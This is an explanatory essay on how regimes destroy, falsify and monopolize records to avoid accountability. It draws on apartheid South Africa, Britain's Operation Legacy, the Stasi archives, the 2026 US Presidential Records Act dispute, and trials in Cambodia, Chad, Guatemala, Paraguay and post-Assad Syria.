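# How Regimes Destroy, Falsify and Monopolize Records to Make Their Rule Permanent

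## What records do, and how a regime can attack them

A record is a document, image or data entry that someone makes in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. Arrest logs, payrolls, birth certificates and cabinet minutes are records. Governments produce them in very large numbers because a police force or a tax office cannot run without them. The same records later allow other people to find out what officials did. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists includes both uses in its description of a record as stored information that serves "as an extension of human memory or to support accountability".

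Rulers who expect to face judgement therefore have a reason to interfere with records. Some burn files before they leave office. Others retouch photographs, invent growth figures, strike people off the citizenship rolls or make it a crime to publish statistics without the state's approval. Each of these methods destroys records, falsifies them or monopolizes them. To monopolize a record is to make sure that nobody outside the regime has anything to compare it with.

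A regime that thoroughly attacks records may become harder to remove as well as harder to hold to account. *Reversal* is the removal of a regime or the undoing of what it has done. *Accountability* consists of trials, vetting, restitution and public truth-telling about what a regime did. *Entrenchment* means that a regime has become so secure that no ordinary route to removing it remains. These outcomes are distinct, since a ruler can fall but escape trial for lack of evidence, or stay in power for decades even though the whole country knows about the killings. So evidence that missing files hamper trials does not show that they keep anyone in office.

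Artificial intelligence has revived the question because a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can write plausible false documents far faster than any office of forgers. Many people also now ask chatbots about the past, and whoever controls a chatbot can change its answers for all users at once.

### Registries and official statistics

Most records are only evidence of an event, so if a clerk loses an arrest report, the arrest still took place. A registry is an official list, such as of births, citizens or landowners, whose entries create or prove legal status. According to the Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2022), a public-health organization, registering a birth establishes a legal identity and registering a death retires it. ELRA's *Legal effects of Registration* explains that in Greece a property right does not exist until it is registered, and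 a buyer who holds a deed but never registers it cannot invoke any right under it. Altering an old police report changes what people can prove about the past, but an official who alters a registry may also change what someone owns now.

Official statistics are the figures that a state agency compiles and publishes about the economy or the population, often from registries. The World Health Organization's *Civil registration and vital statistics* names civil registration, the continuous and compulsory recording of births, deaths and similar events, as the main source of figures on births and deaths. When WHO estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic was associated with 14.9 million extra deaths, 84 of 197 countries had no mortality data to contribute. Some states have never registered deaths well, so a gap like that need not come from concealment, but it shows how much a government could hide by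 letting registration lapse.

### What a successor needs records for

After a regime falls, people need different records for different tasks. The United Nations' *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2015), a guide to archives for field missions and transitional governments, describes these uses in some detail.

Prosecutors who want to try a general or a president usually have to connect an office in the capital with a killing somewhere else. To do that, they trace how information moved, using the registers in which an office logged the documents it sent and received, and the reports that subordinate units sent to headquarters. A vetting panel, which decides who may stay in public service, relies more on personnel files. The United Nations guide advises scepticism about a repressive regime's paperwork in general but describes personnel files as often reliable, because they determine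 benefits and employees therefore want their years of service and injuries on the job entered correctly.

Families of the missing face a harder search, because a state that makes someone disappear also denies holding them. Investigators often combine what relatives, churches and human rights groups collected at the time with morgue, cemetery and hospital records and whatever the security services left behind.

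Property claims depend on several documents and can fail if one is missing. A family that wants a confiscated house back may have to show that a grandfather owned it, that he is dead, and that they are his heirs, which can require a land register, a death record and a probate file. Where no land registry exists, maps together with school records or family papers can at least show who lived where. People who have lost their citizenship or their vote need proof of their earlier status, such as a voter list or a court file. After the authorities destroyed the identity documents of people fleeing Kosovo in 1999, a European Union mission and its partners copied 12,391 registry books of births, marriages and deaths in Serbia and gave the copies to Kosovo's registration agency.

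To show that an election result or an official figure was false, people need other records to compare it with. Checking a national vote total means adding up the counts from individual polling stations again, and checking a published death toll requires local death registrations or burial records.

Who has to produce the evidence also matters. When the United States compensated citizens of Japanese ancestry for their internment in the Second World War, it checked claims against the government's card for each person sent to a camp and against lists that Japanese-American organizations had compiled. The tribunal that compensated victims of American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, by contrast, began by asking claimants to document their injuries themselves.

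### Destroying, falsifying and monopolizing

Destroying a record leaves a later court or claimant with an accusation and no document to check it against. Deliberate destruction is also hard to prove, since neglect or an accidental fire can leave the same empty shelf. But the UN Archives glossary defines destruction as eliminating a record "beyond any possible reconstruction", which is difficult in a bureaucracy because it makes so many copies. A report exists in at least two copies, the sender's and the recipient's, and some headquarters pass each field office's reports on to all the other field offices. Police forces circulate requests for information about a suspect, so traces of that person can outlast the central file.

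Hiding a record works as well as burning it until someone finds it. Guatemala's police told the country's truth commission, an official body that investigates past abuses, that they had destroyed all their records, but the state's human rights ombudsman found the records in 2005. Governments that come after a regime also destroy files. Greece destroyed 16 million files on its citizens' political activities in 1989, fifteen years after its dictatorship ended.

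Falsification leaves a document that leads whoever checks it to the wrong conclusion. The glossary of UN Archives, which takes many of its definitions from international standards, defines three properties that help distinguish the forms of falsification. A record has *authenticity* if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, from the stated author and the stated time. It has *integrity* if it is complete and unaltered, and *reliability* if it represents the facts completely and accurately. A forged order lacks authenticity, and a genuine order with a missing page lacks integrity. If a doctor writes "heart failure" on the death certificate of a prisoner who died under torture, and nobody alters the certificate, it has authenticity and integrity but lacks reliability because the cause of death is false.

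Investigators expose each kind of false record differently. To expose a forgery, they examine its *provenance*, the documented origin and history of a record. InterPARES Trust's *provenance*, an entry in a dictionary for archivists, includes both custody and ownership in the term. The stricter version for court evidence is the *chain of custody*, a log of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. To expose an alteration, investigators compare the record with an earlier copy. Neither method helps with the death certificate, because every copy contains the same lie, so investigators need a separate observation, such as an exhumation or a fellow prisoner's account.

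An *independent copy* therefore means either a copy of the record or a separate measurement of the same fact, held by someone the regime does not control. Monopoly means eliminating both kinds. A regime can seize private archives, as Russian security forces did in 2008 when they took twenty years of material on Soviet repression from the Memorial research centre in St. Petersburg. It can also forbid outsiders to collect data, or close its own files to them. None of this changes a word in any official document, and a regime that monopolizes records may even keep them accurate. But monopoly lets the regime destroy or falsify records later without being contradicted.

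An independent copy can become vital when records are stolen, as happened in Timor-Leste. United Nations prosecutors there had deposited duplicates of their files with the UN abroad. In 2006 rioters ransacked the prosecutor-general's office, and thieves took paper files and a computer holding case information.

### Why control matters more than the number of copies

A little arithmetic makes the danger of monopoly clearer. Suppose that *n* holders each have one copy of a record, and that each holder loses it, to a police raid or a leaking roof, with probability *p*. If these losses are independent of one another, the probability that every copy disappears is

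p^n

If 20 holders each have a 90% chance of losing their copy (*p* = 0.9, *n* = 20), and they lose copies independently, the chance of losing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At least one copy therefore survives about 88% of the time. A record can be likely to survive even when each holder is unreliable, provided there are enough of them.

Now add *common-cause loss*, the loss of many copies at once because one decision or failure reaches them all. Let *c* be the probability of an event that destroys every copy. If the event does not happen, which has probability 1 − *c*, the copies face their separate risks as before. The chance of total loss becomes

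c + (1 − c)p^n

With *c* = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 39%. The twenty holders are no more careless than before, but the record is now about three times as likely to vanish.

Doubling the number of copies to forty cuts the chance of total loss from 12% to about 1.5% when the risks are separate, but only from 39% to 31% when the common cause is present. No number of copies can bring that second figure below 30%, the value of *c*. Cutting *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 with only twenty copies lowers it to about 21%, which is better than doubling the copies.

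A regime can destroy records more easily once it holds every copy. While copies sit with exiles, foreign universities and families, it has to find each one, and each search can fail. Once it has gathered them into its own offices, a single order can cover them all. Duplicate reports in provincial police stations offer less protection than copies held outside the government, because the same minister commands every station. They survive mainly when somebody ignores the order or nobody remembers that they exist.

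The values of *p* and *c* here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for dictatorships. But engineers are familiar with this kind of problem. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on failures that share a cause, which can undo the benefit of having backups. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* warns that even small correlations between failures can make estimates of survival "wildly optimistic". Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, model data on a pair of disks that operators check three times a year. In their model, the chance of losing the data within fifty years is 0.8% if faults are independent and 7.8% if a first fault makes the second arrive ten times sooner. One of their examples of a shared cause is an administrator with power over every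 copy, a situation close to that of a state archive.

Baker and colleagues also found that undetected damage can matter more than correlation between faults. With the same disks and independent faults but no regular checks, the chance of loss within fifty years is 79%, because damage builds up in one copy while its owner believes both are intact. Deliberate tampering can go unnoticed in the same way, so an independent copy gives little protection against it unless someone compares that copy with the official one.

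The simple model also leaves out whether people will believe a surviving copy. One copy may be enough if the regime only destroys records, but if it falsifies them, a judge has to choose between the genuine copy and an official version that contradicts it. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) presents a system that helps libraries deal with conflicting copies. Each library obtains its own copy of a journal from the publisher. The libraries' computers then regularly vote by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file that change if the file changes at all. A library whose copy loses the vote by a wide margin replaces it with a good one. In simulations, an attacker who suddenly gained control of a third of the computers could raise a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most 3.5%. This kind of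 protection requires many surviving copies, held by people or institutions that obtained them separately.

### What international norms require

Two sets of United Nations principles set a standard for how governments should treat records. The first builds on an older idea, the "right to the truth", which gained prominence in the 1980s after waves of enforced disappearances, particularly in Latin America (Ciorciari 2012, *Archiving Memory after Mass Atrocities*). The French lawyer Louis Joinet drew up these principles against impunity for the UN in 1997, and the American lawyer Diane Orentlicher revised them eight years later. Her *Updated Set of Principles for the Protection and Promotion of Human Rights* (2005) defines impunity as the impossibility, in law or in fact, of bringing perpetrators to account. The principles give every people a right to know about past atrocities and victims'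 families a right to know their relatives' fate, whether or not there is a trial. They also require states to preserve archives of violations, and Principle 14 calls for penalties against anyone who removes, destroys, conceals or falsifies those archives.

Under the principles, a person named in a state file may challenge what it says, and the archive must then produce the challenge together with the original. A false entry by the secret police is also evidence of what they did, and the United Nations guide adds that nobody should correct or delete the original.

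The 

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) cover published figures. They require statistical agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain their sources and procedures, and make figures available impartially. They also entitle agencies to comment when others misuse their figures. European statisticians adopted a first version in 1991. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* describes a new board that will advise governments on applying the principles.

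Ciorciari notes that the principles against impunity are influential but not binding, and the statistical board can only advise. Both texts are also weaker on monopoly than on destruction or falsification. The principles against impunity bar states from using formal rules on access as a means of censorship, but principle 14 does not mention a state that makes itself the sole holder of the evidence. The ten statistical principles govern the state's own agencies, and none protects a university or a newspaper that publishes a rival figure.

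## Destroying files before power changes hands

The UN principles against impunity call for penalties against officials who destroy archives of abuses. But officials who destroy files on a large scale often have written permission from their government. They then have to choose which files to destroy, dispose of large amounts of paper, and leave as little evidence as possible that the files existed.

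Three governments that were about to lose power left enough evidence to show how they destroyed or removed their files. South Africa's white-minority government destroyed security files while it negotiated the end of apartheid between 1990 and 1994. British officials burned or removed files as colonies became independent, under a programme known as Operation Legacy. East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), began destroying its own files in the autumn of 1989. The South African account is the fullest because the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated the abuses of apartheid, had legal powers to search premises and seize papers. The TRC published its findings in *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of its final report.

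### Getting legal cover

South Africa's Archives Act of 1962 made it a crime to destroy a state record without authorization, which from 1979 only the Director of Archives could give. Legally, the State Archives Service had some of the widest powers of any national archive, but the Act exempted documents that "from their nature" needed different treatment. The responsible minister told the Senate that these words were meant for secret records. In 1978 the prime minister signed guidelines that let heads of department destroy classified papers and did not mention the Act. The archives service first heard of the guidelines in 1991.

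That year the public learned that the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had destroyed the tape of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela, still a prisoner, and President P. W. Botha. The archives service protested that nobody had authorized the destruction. In response, the president's office obtained an opinion from state lawyers, dated 10 December 1991, that "sensitive" documents were by nature not archives. The NIS obtained another, which added that a sound recording was not a written document and so also fell outside the Act. An office could now declare a file sensitive and destroy it without consulting anyone.

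On 2 June 1993 the Cabinet approved guidelines, modelled on the NIS's own, that extended this freedom to every department. A July circular went further and advised departments to destroy most classified papers they had received from elsewhere. Brian Currin, the director of Lawyers for Human Rights, challenged the circular in the Supreme Court. The government settled in September, agreeing to stop treating classification alone as grounds for bypassing the Act. Five weeks later its lawyers issued a new opinion that upheld the 1991 view and did not mention the settlement. In November 1994, six months after Mandela became president, the NIS was still sending guidelines that violated the settlement.

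The archives service disputed the legal opinions and followed up each allegation of illegal destruction, but it achieved little. The TRC blamed the service's junior rank within the government and a leadership apparently intimidated by the security services. When the Department of Foreign Affairs asked in 1992 to destroy some special-project files, the Director of Archives told it to hand them over instead. The department then claimed that the files were only empty covers, and the director refused his staff's calls for an investigation. Between 1990 and 1994 he never ordered an inspection of an office suspected of destroying records, and nobody used the Act to pursue criminal charges. The July circular reached the press and Currin after one of the service's junior staff reportedly leaked it.

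The TRC thought that officials would probably have destroyed the files whatever the law said, but its evidence about particular offices suggests that legal cover made some difference. The police Security Branch ordered the destruction of its operational records in March 1992, after the NIS had sent it the 1991 opinions. The Department of Prison Services was normally very careful to clear its disposals with the archives service, but it obeyed the 1993 circular, believing it to be an order from a higher authority. A small directorate in the Justice Ministry ignored the same circular, and its comprehensive collection of files on banned people and organizations survived.

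Lawyers also saved some records. Late in 1993 the president's office asked whether the outgoing government could keep cabinet minutes and similar papers, partly to withhold them from "future co-governors". The chief state law adviser and an outside advocate both said it could not. The minutes went to the archives, but the Cabinet closed them to readers for ten years.

### Choosing the files

No government keeps everything. South Africa's archives service estimated that the country preserved about 15% of its state records between 1960 and 1994, and some national archives keep as little as 1%. But normal disposal starts from a list of records that may be destroyed. In October 1991 South Africa's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told a committee of its officers to destroy paper records unless there were very good reasons to keep them. The service moved whatever it still needed to microfilm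 or computers, partly because staff could erase those faster.

In November 1991 the NIS also told other departments to send in all the papers they held from the secretariat of the State Security Council, the body through which ministers and generals had run security policy. The official purpose was to assemble one complete set, and the secretariat's later head swore an affidavit that the NIS had kept it. But the records had large gaps when they reached the archives in 1995. A former official of the council attributed these to routine clear-outs in the 1980s. The TRC could not disprove that, but it suspected that the NIS had collected the papers in order to destroy some of them. Together with the 1993 circular, which told departments to destroy their copies of other offices' papers, the collection meant that a single decision could destroy records once held in many buildings.

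British colonial officials sorted their papers by how a new government might use them. In 1961 the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, instructed colonies not to hand over anything that might embarrass the British government or expose informers, or that ministers of the new state might use unethically. In East Africa, administrators divided their papers into "legacy" files, which the independent government would inherit, and "watch" files, whose existence they were to hide from it. Only British officials of European descent could handle watch files.

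### Destroying them and hiding the gap

Paper records are heavy and take time to burn. Over six to eight months in 1993, NIS headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm, using a steelworks furnace in Pretoria and a second site outside Johannesburg. That weight of ordinary office paper, at about five grams a sheet, would be nearly nine million sheets, and microfilm holds far more pages for the same weight. Some Security Branch offices sent their files to paper companies. British instructions required staff to burn papers to ash and break up the ash, or to sink the papers at sea in weighted crates, in deep water without currents.

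A missing file leaves traces in indexes and in the numbering of its neighbours, so careful officials concealed those too. British rules required staff who removed a watch file from a series to replace it with a dummy. The Security Branch order of 1992 covered both the records and the documentation about them. It seems to have reached local offices by word of mouth, and the TRC never established exactly who gave it or what it said. The NIS deleted references to its most sensitive papers from its electronic index and seldom completed the certificate its own rules required for each destruction.

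These precautions partly worked. The National Intelligence Service had secretly funded an intelligence service in KwaZulu, one of the homelands that the apartheid government set aside for Black South Africans. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found none of that service's records and had to reconstruct its history from the testimony of people who had worked there. The commission also judged that the destruction of state documents had probably hampered its investigations more than anything else.

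### Why files survive anyway

Not all offices obeyed. Eleven Security Branch offices still had some operational files when investigators arrived in 1997. Three offices had kept lists of the files they sent to headquarters for burning, against orders, so investigators could at least learn the names of the lost files. Investigators also found eleven backup tapes of the branch's central database and could read seven of them. In the defence force's archives, 54 boxes of papers from the Eastern Cape had survived because they were used as evidence in an inquest into the murder of the activist Matthew Goniwe.

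Officials also stole files to protect themselves. The TRC described these as "insurance policies", since an operative who expects to take the blame has a reason to keep proof of who gave the order. In 1997 intelligence officers found several trunks of secret papers on South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme. Wouter Basson, the army doctor who had run the programme, had stored them at a former colleague's premises. Private hoards like this are independent copies only in a weak sense, because they are outside the state's control but held by people who don't want the truth to come out.

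Operation Legacy failed in a different way, because Britain kept many of the files it had removed. In the 1950s the colonial authorities in Kenya fought the armed Mau Mau uprising and held tens of thousands of people in camps. In 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture they had suffered in detention. David Anderson, a historian and an expert witness for them, had found surviving correspondence about some 1,500 files that officials flew out of Nairobi shortly before independence in 1963. Under pressure from the case, the Foreign Office located the files in early 2011 at Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire. The government's first count found about 8,800 files there, from 37 former colonies.

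British law normally bars claims this old, but in October 2012 the High Court allowed three to go to trial, partly because so many documents survived that a fair hearing was still possible. In June 2013 the government settled with 5,228 Kenyans for £19.9 million, including their legal costs, and the foreign secretary expressed regret for the abuses. A later action on behalf of about 40,000 people failed in 2018, when another judge refused to waive the time limit. The surviving official files could show how the camps worked, but they were much less useful for proving what had happened to an individual detainee sixty years earlier.

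Some historians think people have exaggerated the cover-up. Much of what the Foreign Office released in 2012 and 2013 is dull routine administration, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because these are the files that officials decided not to burn. The concealment also did not keep the violence out of the history books. Anderson and Caroline Elkins, another expert witness, had each published a book on the hangings and the camps in 2005, when the files at Hanslope Park were still secret.

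### What it costs to repair the damage

The Stasi ran out of time to destroy all its files. Its staff shredded, pulped and burned documents, and tore many up by hand, putting the pieces in bags for later disposal. Citizens began occupying its offices in December 1989 and gradually stopped the destruction. But in the first half of 1990 the interim government and the Round Table, a forum where the old regime negotiated with its opponents, approved the destruction of more records, including those of the foreign intelligence department.

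The occupiers saved about 16,000 bags of hand-torn paper, which Germany's Federal Archives now hold. According to the archives' *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, staff have pieced together 1.7 million pages from 600 bags by hand, and a computer-assisted pilot project reassembled about 91,000 pages from 23 more. Between 40 and 55 million pages remain torn.

Archivists began reassembling the pages by hand in the 1990s. If the 1.7 million pages took about thirty years, they have averaged about 57,000 a year, and the rest would take 700 to 970 years at that pace. It may take even longer, because the staff mainly reassemble pages torn into halves or quarters, leaving the bags that are harder to piece together.

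The computer project was meant to solve this. From 2007 the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Systems and Design Technology developed software to match scanned fragments, and by 2013 it had shown that the method worked in principle. But the project never reached the planned 80% rate of automatic reconstruction. Scanning ended in 2014 and reassembly in 2016. The institute received about €6.5 million, or roughly €71 for each finished page. At that price the remaining pages would cost between €2.8 billion and €3.9 billion. The true figure should be lower, since part of the money went to developing the technology, but the Federal Archives concluded that it could not continue in the same way. It moved to end the contract and planned a market survey to find out whether another supplier could do the job.

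In the meantime archivists choose which bags to open first. They favour bags from units that persecuted individuals and units with few intact files. They also consider regional history, because more than half of the torn paper came from district offices. The recovered documents have already helped to rehabilitate victims and confirm the identity of informers. None of this is possible with shredded paper. The new Stasi records office inspected and then destroyed the few thousand bags of it that survived into 1991.

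### Records that nobody keeps

Officials can avoid the work of destroying files by never creating a lasting record. The TRC noted that many anti-apartheid groups also avoided putting sensitive information on paper, because they feared police raids. Messaging apps have made this much easier. Signal, for instance, lets users set messages to be deleted automatically from every phone in a conversation. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group with that setting switched on, and the public found out only because one of them had added a journalist by mistake.

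The US Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to prevent such losses at the top of government. The Act makes a president's official records public property. The president controls them while in office, but before discarding any he must ask for the written views of the Archivist, who can alert Congress, and then wait sixty days. Anyone who conducts official business on a private messaging account must copy the message to an official one within twenty days. The public can request most records five years after the president leaves office, though he can restrict some categories for up to twelve years.

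On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the whole Act unconstitutional in an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* explains that the executive branch by custom treats that office's opinions as binding. The argument rests partly on the fact that for almost two centuries presidents took their papers home as private property, and Congress bargained for them or bought them. The office accepted that the country had lost valuable records through this custom. But it argued that Congress has no power to preserve a president's papers merely for posterity, and that taking them is no more legitimate than taking a Supreme Court justice's. The administration also says that advisers speak less candidly if they expect publication.

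The next day the White House counsel issued new instructions to staff. They still had to preserve emails and documents, but they had to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. The counsel encouraged them to copy any such information into an email or memo. They could then delete the text, because it was no longer unique.

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued within days, and two other organizations followed. On 20 May, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Act was probably constitutional. He reasoned that Congress can declare in advance that presidential records are federal property and then regulate them as it does other property. He gave little weight to the supposed burden on the presidency,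 because every president since 1978 had complied, including Donald Trump in his first term. The delay before publication also let advisers speak freely.

Bates found a substantial risk that messages on personal devices, records that the president or vice president created themselves, and anything the president chose to discard would be lost. At the hearing, the government's lawyers could not promise that the president would notify the Archivist before discarding records. Bates did not find that anyone had destroyed records. The government told him that it archived texts from work phones, and he accepted that the National Archives was still preserving what it held. He ordered White House staff to comply with the Act, and CBS News reported that the order would take effect on 26 May. The order does not bind the president or the vice president, because courts generally do not issue orders to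 a president about his official duties.

Under earlier rulings that Bates cited, a president who fully complies with the Act may still destroy the records once the sixty days have passed, and no court can review his judgement that they lack value. The Act makes it hard for him to destroy them secretly, and Congress can use the sixty days to pass a law that saves them.

The administration appealed, arguing only that the entire Act is invalid, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer, sympathizes with much of the administration's case, but he said in an interview for NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that Congress could probably write a valid preservation law. He objected mainly to Congress's automatic access to the records and to the presumption that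 the public will eventually see them. At a hearing on 16 October 2026, three appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify any limit on a president's authority over his own work documents, as Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported.

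## What surviving secret-police files have been used for

Despite the shredding and burning, Germany inherited most of the Stasi's archive. The Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv) reported in 2025 that the surviving paper fills about 112 kilometres of shelves. Finding one person in it would be nearly impossible without the 47.8 million index cards the Stasi also left.

### How the index works

The Stasi split information between two central card indexes, F 16 and F 22, to protect its secrets from its own staff. To look up someone named Anna Meyer, a clerk began with F 16, which lists people by their real names in phonetic order, so that Meyer and Maier stand close together. In most sensitive cases, her card carried a registration number but did not show why the Stasi had registered her, so an employee who saw only F 16 could not tell whether she was a suspect or an informer. The clerk then looked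 up the number in F 22, which is arranged by registration number and shows the type of file but no real name. Archivists today often have to search both indexes before they know whether a file exists.

A case file on a suspect typically contains the reason for opening it, plans for surveillance or harassment, and reports from informers under code names. An informer's file has two parts. The personal part contains the officer's assessment of the informer and often a signed pledge to cooperate, and the working part contains the informer's reports.

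An index can be useful even after the files are gone. The Stasi's foreign intelligence department got rid of nearly all its files in 1990, but the CIA had obtained microfilm of its card indexes. German investigators used this material to identify Rainer Rupp, who had spied on NATO under the code name Topaz, and a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison in 1994. The United States later gave Germany copies of the cards, and archivists still search them in a database called Rosenholz.

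### Reading, vetting and prosecuting in Germany

The Stasi Records Act, which Germany's parliament passed in late 1991, opened the files without the decades of waiting that archive law usually imposes, but it limits who may use them and for what. People may read what the Stasi collected about them, after archivists have blacked out other people's private details, and may ask for the real names behind the code names. Relatives of someone who is dead or missing must give a reason, such as clearing the person of a charge of informing.

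By June 2025 the archive had received 7,540,177 requests under the Act, about 3.5 million of them from private citizens. The first search finds no file for roughly 40% of applicants. People are still applying for the first time, with 39,825 people or their relatives doing so in the two years to June 2025. Some needed the files for a practical purpose, such as proving to a pension office that they had been in prison.

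The other four million requests came from public bodies, researchers and journalists. About 1.75 million of them were checks on public employees. Vetting people for public office by checking their past links to a secret police or ruling party is called *lustration*. Under the German system the archive reports what it finds and the employer decides what to do, so a teacher who had informed briefly at eighteen could keep their job, while a senior judge would lose theirs for the same past. The law still allows checks on some office-holders until the end of 2030.

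The files were used much less for criminal trials. The legal scholars Klaus Marxen, Gerhard Werle and Petra Schäfter count about 750 people convicted by German courts of crimes connected with the East German state, including shootings at the border. Fewer than 50 of them received unsuspended prison sentences. Most of what the Stasi did to people, such as spying on them or wrecking their careers, had not been a crime under East German law. Even Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi for 32 years, went to prison for murdering two policemen in 1931. The prosecution relied partly on old investigation papers that he had kept in his safe.

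### Evidence against named officials

Secret-police files have been stronger evidence in court when the crimes were killings and the documents linked them to the people in charge. *Archives and Human Rights* (edited by Boel, Canavaggio and González Quintana) collects accounts of several such cases, including the trials of Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia and of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad.

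The Khmer Rouge ran a prison in Phnom Penh called S-21, now the Tuol Sleng museum. Its commander, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, fled when Vietnamese troops took the city in January 1979 and left the prison's archive behind. It held prisoner lists, photographs, execution logs and thousands of confessions, some with Duch's handwritten orders on them. At his trial before a court that Cambodia had set up with the United Nations, he accepted that much of the handwriting was his. The judges used the prison's lists to conclude that at least 12,272 people had died there, and said the true number was probably higher because the lists were incomplete. They convicted him in 2010, and an appeal chamber raised his sentence to life two years later.

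In 2001, Human Rights Watch staff found the files of Chad's political police on the floor of its abandoned headquarters. Statisticians counted 1,265 messages sent directly to Hissène Habré, Chad's former president, about 898 detainees. These messages made it very hard for him to claim ignorance. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

The Guatemalan ombudsman's staff found the police archive, some 80 million pages, by accident while inspecting badly stored explosives at a police base. One set of papers concerned Edgar Fernando García, a student and trade unionist who disappeared in February 1984. Police orders assigned a unit to the area where he disappeared, and a later document proposed medals for four of its officers for an operation there that day. In 2010 a court sentenced two of the four to 40 years in prison each. In 2013 another court gave the same sentence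 to Héctor Bol de la Cruz, the former national police chief.

Only police were convicted in these cases. Guatemala's truth commission blamed the army for most of the killing, but the army has never opened its archives in the same way. The police archive is not secure either. The authorities removed its long-serving director in 2018, and the historian Kirsten Weld subtitled her chapter in Boel and colleagues "lost and found and lost – and found? – again". By then the University of Texas held millions of scanned pages, a copy outside the Guatemalan government's control.

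Martín Almada, a teacher whom Paraguay's police had tortured under the dictator Alfredo Stroessner, used a new constitutional right to ask for his own police file. In December 1992, a tip led him and a judge to a police station outside Asunción, where they found the police archive known as the "Archives of Terror". It contained a Chilean invitation to the founding meeting of Operation Condor, a joint campaign by South American dictatorships to hunt one another's exiles.

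The archive has had a limited effect on trials in Paraguay. A court had already sentenced Pastor Coronel, head of the police investigations department, to 25 years in May 1992, seven months before the archive was discovered. Later prosecutors could use the files but worked slowly. Eusebio Torres, a former police officer, received a 30-year sentence for torture only in 2024, almost half a century after the crime.

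### Syria since December 2024

When Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, its officials left millions of confidential documents behind. In the chaos, people destroyed, looted or burned some of them, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *A Blind Spot in Post-Assad Syria*. People also posted photographs of files online. In Enab Baladi's *Assad's prisons archive at risk of being lost*, Mohammad al-Abdallah, director of the human rights group Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC), warned that forged or altered copies could circulate among these photographs and discredit the real ones.

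Several groups now hold the files. The Middle East Institute reported that the interim authorities had many of them and needed help to secure them. By the end of January 2025, SJAC (2025) and a Syrian forensic team had digitized more than 700,000 documents from sites that included Sednaya prison and the headquarters of General Intelligence. Another 134,000 files reached the German broadcaster NDR, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Those files date from the mid-1990s to the month Assad fell and document more than 10,000 killings. A year after Assad fell, many families still had no answers, and officials and investigators told ICIJ that finding them could take more than a decade.

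Courts have moved faster than the archivists. Atef Najib, a cousin of Assad who headed the Political Security branch in Daraa when the uprising began there in 2011, went on trial on 26 April 2026. On 11 August the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus convicted him and seven absent defendants, including Assad, of crimes against humanity and war crimes, and sentenced all eight to death. Human Rights Watch (2026), which observed several sessions, found that the case presented in court rested almost entirely on witnesses, even though many interrogation records and execution orders survive. The evidence seems to have included little about what each absent defendant had done.

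SJAC's *Inside the Trial of Atef Najib et al. #3* reports that the court displayed an official record of detained children on 19 May. Najib, who had earlier denied detaining any child, now named five who had passed through his branch, but he said that the police had issued the record and that another agency had held the children. He also told the judge that nobody took minutes of the security meetings after 18 March 2011 and that for several days officers passed on reports only by word of mouth. He had an obvious reason to say this whether or not it was true. If it is true, the most important orders may have left no record in his branch, though his superiors in Damascus may have kept their own.

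SJAC objected that the court had rushed the case through nine hearings. Its *Major Flaws in the Trial Against Atef Najib* (2026) criticizes poor evidence collection and testimony that did not connect Najib to the crimes. SJAC's *Fair-trial shortcomings in Syria's transitional justice process* (2026) explains that the group had also given prosecutors witnesses and documents from its own database. Its objections are therefore unlikely to reflect sympathy for the defence.

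A week after the Najib verdict, the court sentenced another of Assad's cousins, Wassim al-Assad, to death, and by 6 December courts in Damascus had ruled on ten former government figures, the state news agency reported (Knesawi (2026), in *Şam'dan Dünyaya Uzanan Davalarda Devrik Rejimin Önde Gelen İsimleri Adalet Karşısında*). Officials want 500 trials in five years. Witnesses may be enough to convict a man whom people saw giving orders in the street, but they are much less help against someone who signed papers in Damascus. For those cases, somebody will have to index the files first.

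### How far to trust the files

A secret-police file is better evidence of what officers did than of what they believed. The confessions from S-21 are an extreme example, since prisoners under torture admitted to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, and sometimes for all three. The UN Convention against Torture forbids courts to use statements made under torture as evidence, except to show that the torturer obtained them. Duch's judges could therefore use a confession to prove that the prison had held and interrogated someone, but not that the person was a spy.

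Informer files are harder to judge, because the officers who wrote them had recruitment targets. An officer could make a casual contact look like a recruit, or keep counting an informer who had stopped cooperating. The Stasi also opened a preliminary file on a possible informer before approaching them, so a person could have a registration number without knowing it. The usual figure for Stasi informers in 1989 is about 189,000. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued for about 109,000, partly because he thought the higher figure counted some people twice and included others who had supplied no information.

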